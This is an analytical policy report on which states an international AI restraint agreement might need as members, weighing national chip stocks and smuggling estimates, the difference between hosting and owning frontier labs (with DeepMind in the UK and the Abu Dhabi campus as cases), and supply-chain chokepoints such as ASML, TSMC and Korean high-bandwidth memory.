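Two other estimates are within about a factor of two of Epoch's median. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had put the total lower, at 452,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because he assumed fewer of the newest chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch's median, though the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

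Trade statistics offer an independent check on part of the flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. The gap is not proof, since countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons.

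Uncertainty about smuggling doesn't change China's status, because its legal stock alone meets the threshold, but it matters for other states. Epoch's interval for smuggling to China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about forty times the minimum of 32,500 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If analysts can be that unsure about the most closely watched destination in the world, they could easily miss 32,500 chips in Russia. Missing 325,000 would be much harder, so if the threshold were set at that level, a low official count would be better evidence that a state is below it.

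### Scattered clusters

A national total also doesn't show how the chips are divided among sites. According to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), the EU plans 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and five sites about four times as large. Together they would have up to 975,000, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month if they worked as one machine, but even one of the five large sites would take nearly ten months on its own.

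China has a similar problem. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents planned for 2026, Horinger has about 100,000. China would have to link several sites of that size to finish such a run in 90 days.

Whether scattered chips should count depends on how well developers can train a model across distant sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to train across sites more often as single sites run out of electricity. Drafters would therefore be wise to count the whole stock, even though this will overrate states with many small clusters. Requiring a single large site would encourage states to spread their chips out.

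Surveys also leave out small clusters. Pilz and colleagues include a system only if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so the survey excluded new systems with fewer than about 2,000. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. If the leading system now has 1.4 million chips, the cut-off has risen to 14,000, which is enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three weeks.

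### A fixed number or a fixed share

Drafters could require a state to join if it has more than a set number of chips, or if it has more than a set share of the world total. The choice makes little difference at first, because 1% of the world total at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, not far from the 325,000 derived above. But the total grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate 1% would be about 1.35 million by the end of 2027.

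The table applies both rules to the announced projects. Each country's share is its total gigawatt-scale plans listed in Europe 2031, divided by the same source's forecast of 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2031. Power is a crude measure of compute, but using it avoids guessing which chips each site will contain.

| State | At least 325,000 H100-equivalents | At least 1% of world capacity in 2031 |
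|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, now | Yes |
| China | Yes, now | Yes, about 15% |
| EU | Probably now, as a bloc | Yes, over 4% |
| UK | If its largest planned site goes ahead | No, at most 0.5% |
| UAE | If built | Yes, 1.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | If built | Narrowly not, 0.9% |
| India | If built | Yes, 1.4% |
| South Korea | If built | Narrowly, 1.1% |
| Japan | Probably, if built | Not on the plans listed |
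| Russia | Not established | Not established |

Almost every state in the table would qualify as a frontier state under a fixed threshold, but a threshold set as a share of the world total would exclude the UK and probably Japan. The status of Saudi Arabia and South Korea would then depend on the forecast of that total. With no change in their own stocks, Saudi Arabia would qualify if the world total were 340 gigawatts instead of 370, and South Korea would not qualify if it were 410.

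A threshold based on a state's share of the world's AI chips is good for identifying the states that are keeping up with the leaders, but it is a poor guide to which states could break an agreement, because American companies can push another country below the threshold just by buying more chips.

A fixed number avoids this, but it should be lowered as the computation needed for a given capability falls. If that requirement keeps falling threefold a year, a system that takes 325,000 chips to build today would take about 36,000 in two years, while the 1% threshold would rise to 1.35 million. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would then have almost three times the chips it needed to build the restricted system, but less than a tenth of the number required to meet the 1% threshold.

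## Hosting a frontier lab versus owning one

Counting chips is not enough to identify which government could stop people from using them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses some of these chips to develop the Gemini models. The British and American governments could both claim authority over that work. The UK is a host state, meaning that some of the lab's staff, chips or model weights (trained parameters) are in its territory. The United States is the owner state, because the company that controls the lab has its legal seat there. A membership test based on ownership would give a different list of states from one based on hosting.

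### Six links between a lab and a state

International law recognises both kinds of claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore have a claim to the same data centre. Whether any of them prevails depends on its power to enforce the claim, its agreements with the other governments and the company's cooperation.

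A lab can be linked to a state in six ways, and these links often connect it to different states. The table lists the powers each link could give a state, though many governments would have to pass a law before using them.

| Link | What it lets a government do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat of the parent company | Order the whole group to halt, including foreign subsidiaries; demand records; block a sale of the parent | Managers abroad have to obey, and the seat can move |
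| Headquarters of the lab | Order the local company to halt; inspect its offices; block a sale of the lab or set conditions | The parent can continue the work elsewhere |
| Place of the researchers | Forbid the work on its soil and prosecute those who continue; search their premises | Researchers can emigrate |
| Place of the training chips | Cut the power; inspect or seize the hardware | It reaches only the chips on its soil, and the operator may wipe or lock them |
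| Place of the weights | Seize a copy; forbid its export | Other copies may exist abroad |
| Source of the money | Vote the shares, if the state owns them; refuse further funding | It gives no authority to halt, inspect or seize anything |

Hosting the chips gives a government the most physical power, because police can enter a data centre and a utility can cut its electricity without foreign help. An order to the parent company reaches further but works only if managers carry it out. Weights are the easiest to lose control of. A government that seizes one copy gains the model without depriving the lab of it.

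*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, separates control of computing power into three levels: the territory where the data centres are located, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the companies that make their chips. The chip maker's government can stop further deliveries to almost everyone. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which they had this information.

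### Google DeepMind and the United Kingdom

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The combined lab has its headquarters in London, so the UK hosts its management and many of its researchers.

The UK cannot host most of DeepMind's chips. Even if DeepMind had every AI chip in Europe to itself, more than a third of its computing power would be on other continents, and the real share is presumably much larger. Google designed the chips that provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Most of DeepMind's computing power is therefore outside the UK, on chips whose owner and maker are also foreign.

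The UK could certainly stop work in London. Its ministers have been looking for suitable powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Part 4 would let them give directions to regulated organisations for national security reasons, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, described in the campaign group ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, but only those in the UK.

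In October 2026 the government tabled a clause of its own with a much wider reach. It would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refused (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. The clause could therefore apply to Google's work in California, but British officials can't enter a building there without American consent, so in practice the threat would be to Google's business in Britain.

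Parliament could also pass a new law quickly. In April 2025 the government recalled it during the Easter recess to approve emergency powers over British Steel. The law lets ministers direct how steelmakers use certain assets, and it did not nationalise British Steel (American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions*, 2025). Ministers wanted to keep the steelworks running, not to stop an activity as they would here, but a government with a majority could legislate for that just as fast.

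The UK's powers over a sale are better established. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers intervene in any transaction with a British connection that could threaten national security, whether the buyer is British or foreign (Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime*). The Act was passed too late to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind, but it would cover a future sale of the lab. Ministers usually set conditions instead of blocking a deal. When the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, they required certain hardware and manufacturing capacity to stay in the UK, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). A similar condition could keep DeepMind's equipment in London, but it would not stop its researchers from leaving.

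Export controls might stop DeepMind from sending weights or code abroad. The Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI, though it covers a range of software and technology with both civilian and military uses. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that such rules mainly prevent transfers out of the country and would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. They also have no effect on a copy already in California.

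The UK could close Google's London laboratory, seize any servers there and prevent a sale, but it could not stop Google from giving the work to its American researchers and continuing on American chips. Losing the London staff might delay Gemini considerably, but only Washington could order Google to stop in both countries.

British ministers are also reluctant to act alone. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK law on AI could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers already delay or withhold 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. Smith also writes that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, which makes sense only if DeepMind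 counts as American.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is close to the reverse case, since the UAE will host many chips but not the headquarters of the American labs that use them. G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, leads construction with American partners. The first 200 megawatts belong to Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. In late October 2026, those 200 megawatts were still due to start operating by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

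American companies will have most of the advanced chips in the UAE. Under a 2025 agreement with Washington, the country can reportedly import 500,000 a year, of which G42 gets a fifth (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). The first licences, in October 2025, went to American customers such as Oracle (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*, 2025). The Commerce Department later let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

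In July 2026 the United States replaced individual licences with a list of approved chip recipients, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes UAE government agencies and eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Google. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are on it only until 6 April 2027. To stay on it after that, they must become American companies or apply for a new approval. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and existing restrictions on how recipients use the chips still apply to all of them.

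Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle to shut down the clusters they run in the UAE, and the UAE could cut the electricity. An agreement would need only one of the two governments to act to halt training there, provided the other did not restart the machines.

The chips G42 owns are harder for Washington to control. G42 is not an American company, so the United States can threaten to stop deliveries but has no comparable power to order a shutdown. If G42's approval lapsed in April, the chips it already had would keep running.

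American officials are trying to monitor how those chips are used. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let Washington confirm nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules (The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*). The plan may be less advanced than that. After a meeting with Emirati officials in March, the State Department said only that G42 and its partners were exploring the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). A restraint agreement could use such a system to detect a forbidden training run, but somebody in Abu Dhabi would still have to stop it.

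Only the UAE could take over the campus by ordinary means, because its police and soldiers are there. Export rules are a weak barrier to this. The July rule approves Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, as recipients of AI chips, so they apparently would not need a licence to take chips from an American company unless the restrictions on use applied. The bigger obstacles are practical. The American companies could delete their weights and withdraw their engineers and software, and Washington would surely stop all further deliveries. The UAE would then have working chips that it could not easily repair or replace.

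G42's first allowance of 35,000 GB300s could still be enough for a large training run. These chips are equivalent to almost 90,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The UAE would not have to seize anything from an American company, as long as G42 had received its full allowance and had people who knew how to train the model.

A state with no legal claim to the campus could also disable it. The Next Web reports that Iran has threatened the Stargate site, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

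### Why investment stakes are the weakest link

Investors connect labs to still more states. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has raised $49 billion through an AI fund (Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). The Japanese group SoftBank has invested in OpenAI and is a partner in Stargate UAE (Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 receives US approval for advanced artificial intelligence chip exports*).

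These investments do not let the UAE or Japan order a lab to stop. Shareholders can vote, and large ones may negotiate a board seat or access to information, but a minority shareholder cannot normally overrule the board. Japan's link to OpenAI is especially indirect because SoftBank is a private-sector company. The Japanese government would first have to make SoftBank act, and SoftBank could then use only the rights its shares gave it.

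The best evidence comes from American investment in G42. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in 2024, after G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The deal included a board seat for Microsoft and the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The American private equity firm Silver Lake has also invested. Washington has nevertheless given G42 only temporary access to chips, and G42's executives have reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to Americans. If a board seat and audit rights gave the United States too little control over G42, a Gulf fund with a minority stake in an American lab is unlikely to have more control over that lab.

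A host or owner state can also take away an investor's influence. In a case involving the companies Ligeance and Sichuan, a British order removed the acquirer's representatives from the board of a subsidiary doing sensitive work and put a government observer there, according to Dechert. The United States also screens foreign investments, though companies that join its list of approved chip recipients in the UAE will have to submit fewer investments for review, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

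Investors' one real form of leverage is to refuse more money. This could hurt a lab that is losing billions and needs new data centres, at least until it finds another investor, but it would not affect the chips and staff the lab has already paid for. A membership test that counted stakes would include far too many states, since any country whose pension funds held shares in Google's parent company would have a stake in a frontier lab.

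### Counting owners or counting hosts

Very few states count as owners. The companies with the leading models are legally based in the United States, and their closest followers are in China. A looser standard would add France because of Mistral.

Counting host states gives a longer list, though how long depends on what counts as hosting. The UK qualifies if the test is where a lab has its headquarters. If the test is where a lab has research offices, several more European countries qualify because American labs employ researchers there. If the test is where the chips are, the UAE will qualify when its campus is running, and Malaysia might too. Counting any data centre would be too broad to be useful, since Richardson and colleagues found existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. A host test therefore needs a minimum size, such as enough chips to complete a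 restricted training run in 90 days.

The short list of owners has a serious gap, because labs can move. If the United States and China joined an agreement and the UAE stayed out, researchers could leave an American lab, set up an Emirati company and train a model on G42's chips with money from an Emirati fund. The United States could still claim authority over the American citizens among them, but not over the new company or its other employees. A test based on owners would have missed the UAE, because it was not an owner state when the agreement was signed. Investors matter most in this situation, because their state could offer a departing team both money and chips.

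A company can also move its legal seat. Skadden's *Coming to America* (2026) describes how multinational groups can transfer their headquarters to the United States, and the tax their shareholders may owe on the move. A lab trying to escape a restraint agreement would be leaving the United States instead, and might accept a large tax bill to do so. The members could forbid such moves, but would have to do so before a company tried one.

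G42 could create the opposite problem. If it became an American company, its chips would stay in Abu Dhabi but have an American owner. The UAE could no longer claim to be an owner state, but it would keep the same power over the buildings, the electricity supply and most of the people on site.

### Does binding the owner bind its foreign sites?

Those who would count only owners can reply that a state's authority over its companies already extends abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. American chip controls also follow ownership, so a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. If the United States promised that no American company would exceed the limits, that would cover Google's staff in London and OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi.

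Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how far this authority reaches. They collected public information on 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of them by value, and 56% by value of the projects with a reported AI purpose. Richardson and colleagues combined these figures with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil:

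US reach = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

For AI data centres, the result is about 80%. Using the customs-based estimate that 72% of AI computing power is in the United States would bring it closer to 88%. All of these figures are rough. They treat the money invested in a project as a measure of its computing power, and Chinese projects are probably under-represented, which would overstate American reach. On the other hand, the operators for 36% of the investment were not identified, and some may be American.

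Even the highest figure leaves out a lot. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. They also expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host government before using its authority over a site abroad. A host that objected could forbid the local subsidiary to comply, or take over the site.

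The argument for counting only owners is therefore convincing only for hosts that could not continue frontier development after the owner state ordered its companies to stop. The UK has the researchers to continue but, for now, probably not the chips, while the UAE will soon have the chips but may lack enough experienced researchers. The two would be more dangerous together than either looks alone if British researchers moved to Abu Dhabi or rented computing power there.

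The answer also depends on what the agreement limits. If it only caps training runs, the states that host chips matter most, and the United States could enforce the cap on DeepMind largely through Google's data centres. If it also restricts research, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would need to see what DeepMind's staff are working on in London, and foreign officials cannot inspect there without British consent.

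Drafters could ask many hosts for less than full membership, much as Scher and colleagues suggest for Taiwan. A host could promise to admit inspectors, to leave a foreign company's data centre shut once the owner state had closed it, and to refuse permission for a new lab staffed by people leaving a restricted one.

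## Leverage over the chip supply chain

A host's promise to keep a data centre shut matters only if the data centre has chips, and no country can make the best AI chips entirely on its own. Some suppliers are in states without a leading laboratory. The clearest case is the Netherlands, which the other tests give little reason to include, even though every factory that makes leading AI chips depends on Dutch machines. A test based on supply would include such states, much as the IAEA considers uranium production when it picks the members most advanced in atomic energy.

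A chokepoint is a step in making AI chips that only one or a few suppliers can perform. Its value to an agreement depends on how long an outsider would need to replace the supplier. The best evidence comes from China, which has tried harder than anyone else to replace such suppliers.

### From a design to a working server

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Google's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. Google's American partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, China's leading designer, will probably stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

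The British company Arm also contributes to chip design. Nvidia uses Arm's technology in the general-purpose processors it pairs with many of its AI chips. But Intel and AMD sell processors that can do the same job, so Arm gives the UK some influence but not a chokepoint. SoftBank, the Japanese investor in OpenAI, owns most of Arm.

Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest features. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for them, so Germany as well as the Netherlands could hold up production. China cannot buy these machines, and Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced machines are unlikely to arrive until after 2030. Chinese factories can still make finer circuits with older equipment by exposing each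 layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and carries a higher risk of defects.

Japan's strength is in the other machines and materials. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and Japanese companies such as JSR make most of the photoresist for advanced chips. It is uncertain how long a newcomer would need to match them. But photoresist has a short shelf life, so losing its supplier would disrupt a factory much sooner than losing access to new machines.

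Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic wafers, which hold the circuits that do the calculations, for all four leading American chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030.

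An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory stacks that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM produced outside China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of the component cost of the four American designers' chips by the end of 2025. All three suppliers are effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027.

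TSMC then joins the logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for this step in late 2024 and early 2025, and still take 80–85% of it after a large expansion. The last stage, assembling the finished chips into servers, is much easier to replace because many companies in several countries can do it.

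| Step | Leading suppliers | Position | China's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US) | Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's in computing power (2026) | Huawei, three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss (Germany) | Sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines | Unlikely until after 2030 |
| Other machines and materials | Tokyo Electron, JSR and others (Japan) | Most coating machines and advanced photoresist | Not established |
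| Logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) | Supplies all four leading US designers | SMIC, at about half the density through 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Nearly all supply outside China | CXMT, two generations behind |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Supplies all four leading US designers | Not established |

These steps also depend on one another. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines they need from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands therefore has leverage over memory chips as well as logic chips, although a ban on new machines would take years to have its full effect.

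### What foreign memory decides for Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6%. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The 4% figure includes chips with every kind of memory, while the 1% includes only those with Chinese HBM, so the difference between them is not a forecast of decline. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028, when it would be just under a million H100-equivalents.

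Epoch's median estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's chips by their memory:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips need foreign memory, but they provide about 44% of the computing power if each 950 counts as half an H100, because the 910C is stronger by this measure. The 950PR avoids the memory shortage, but Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers.

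Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion. But South Korea could allow its companies to sell the memory openly, which could add some 10 million H100-equivalents in a single year, about five times China's stock at the end of 2025.

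South Korea's supply therefore has a large effect on whether China can compete with the United States, but much less on whether it can build a restricted system at all. Even without foreign memory, a year of production at the 2028 level would give China three times the 325,000 H100-equivalents needed to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The run would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

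Estimates of China's own memory supply also vary. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* suggests that Chinese factories could make enough memory in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a forecast of only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips for the same year, which is closer to Epoch's figure. South Korea has much more power over a country with no memory industry than over China. Such a country would have to import HBM to make AI chips, unless it accepted slower memory, as Huawei did for the 950PR.

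### How suppliers could help or harm an agreement

A supplier that belongs to a restraint agreement can stop deliveries to a state that breaks the agreement. How soon this reduces the violator's supply of new chips depends on what the supplier withholds. A ban on memory exports would reduce it within months, since Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a Huawei chip. A ban on lithography machines would leave the violator's existing factories running, though they would eventually need spare parts and maintenance.

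Announcing an export ban in advance can give its target time to stockpile. The United States announced tighter limits on memory sales to China in December 2024, and Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million memory stacks there in the month before they took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that was enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. China's stockpile reached 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published in 2025, therefore forecast that memory would not become Huawei's bottleneck until 2026. Drafters should have export bans ready to take effect immediately, since a month's warning could let a violator stockpile enough for a year or more.

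Suppliers can also help inspectors count chips. If each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a country that has received 13 million stacks can have made at most about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI used a similar method to estimate Huawei's 2026 output, adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. Its result closely matches the 1.5 million chips that, according to the Wall Street Journal, Huawei expected to ship. A treaty could require SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC to report their sales by customer, which would be more accurate than relying on press reports. But the method would have missed the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's units, because that chip does not use HBM.

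A supplier outside the agreement could weaken it by selling to other outsiders. Korean companies now have little reason to look for new customers because they can sell all the HBM they make, but a limit on training might lead the four leading American designers to buy less. Those designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, more than half of it on memory. If they bought less, the suppliers would have spare capacity just when outsiders most wanted it. Demand for running existing models would offset some of the loss, but members may still have to compensate the suppliers.

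The threat to withhold supply also works only once, and American rules already block most sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, so South Korea cannot threaten to stop them to make Beijing sign. It could offer to resume sales, but that would give China more chips. Offering finished chips in data centres that admit inspectors would be safer than offering memory, because inspectors could see how the chips were being used.

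### Company seats and factory sites

Suppliers, like AI laboratories, often have their head office in one country and their facilities in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. For each of 47 countries and territories, it records which elements local companies supply and which are produced there, whether by local or foreign producers. It calls each link between a country or territory and an element a position.

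Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, but four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. An agreement that listed states by company headquarters would therefore include Switzerland for production that happens mostly elsewhere, while one that listed them by factory location would include Vietnam for work that foreign companies may control.

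Liu and Turobov stress that neither link proves that a government is in control. Micron is American, but it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so even the American share of HBM depends partly on other governments. Conversely, SK Hynix makes ordinary memory at a factory in Wuxi, China, but the company is South Korean.

The number of positions a country holds is a poor guide to its leverage, because several companies supplying the same element count as one position, and a monopoly counts the same as a role that twenty other countries can fill. Drafters looking for necessary members would also need to know how quickly the other holders of each position could expand.

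Governments may also overlook the leverage they have. The study compares these positions with 117 policy and regulatory documents, and a third of the 137 elements appear in none of them. Four others, including public subsidies and technical standards, account for about a third of all references. A government that has never considered a supplier strategically important is unlikely to have export controls ready for it.

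### The reach of American rules

The case for requiring South Korea or the Netherlands to join is weaker if the United States can already direct their companies. American export rules cover some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses both. The December 2024 memory controls applied in this way to suppliers that were mostly Korean, and Epoch AI found that the controls effectively closed the Chinese market to them.

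An agreement that included the United States could therefore start without waiting for every supplier to ratify, but it would depend on U.S. policy staying the same. In December 2025 the United States chose to loosen its own controls when the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, as McGuire describes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The 600,000 or so H200s waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make that year.

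American rules also cannot restrain the United States itself. If an American laboratory broke the limits with Washington's approval, the only other governments that could cut its supply of new chips would be those of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. They would have to confront an ally that some of them rely on for defence, and the United States would still have its existing chips. But an agreement that gave each of these governments its own legal duty to withhold supplies would give China some assurance that the limits bound both sides.

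### Installed chips and substitutes

Suppliers have no control over most chips they have already delivered. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, delaying an agreement by nine months would roughly double the computing power outside suppliers' control.

Control over future deliveries also gives less leverage as substitutes appear. In 2026 Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. South Korea would then have little leverage over China from withholding HBM.

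The advantage from better factories and designs, by contrast, is growing. Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and Epoch expects this to reach nine times by 2028. The weakness of each chip will increasingly limit Huawei, and SMIC cannot easily fix this without advanced lithography. The Netherlands is therefore likely to remain necessary to a long agreement for longer than South Korea, at least for restraining China. Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030.

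Using a chokepoint also speeds up the search for alternatives. Export controls push Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its software. Epoch says this process is at an early stage, and Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

### Taiwan's signature

Taiwan has the strongest position in the chain because one company there both makes the logic wafers and packages the finished chips. Its legal position is the weakest in the chain because most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing claims it as part of China. A treaty open only to states would exclude Taiwan, while one that listed it as an equal party might keep China from signing. Beijing could also claim that its own signature covered Taiwan, which neither Taipei nor Washington would accept.

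Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement, modelled on Taiwan's nuclear inspections, that avoids the problem by separating obligations from membership. The World Trade Organization is another precedent. Taiwan joined it in 2002 as a separate customs territory, weeks after China, which shows that both can belong to the same body if its rules do not require members to be states. Taiwan's agreement would have to cover exports as well as inspections, because the chips TSMC makes for its customers matter more than the few AI chips in Taiwan's own data centres.

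China has its own reason to want Taiwanese production to continue. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The estimate is based partly on a model of an interruption to Taiwan's supply.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Some of the suppliers already belong to a political pact. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the State Department has published. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

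The declaration covers "sensitive technologies", which include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. It also covers "critical infrastructure", including ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories affirmed that protecting both "is a shared endeavour" and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies.

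None of this obliges a signatory to refuse a sale. The declaration does not create trade bans or treaty-like duties, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. It also lacks a common list of controlled technologies, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If South Korea signed it, the declaration would still allow Samsung to sell memory to an outsider.

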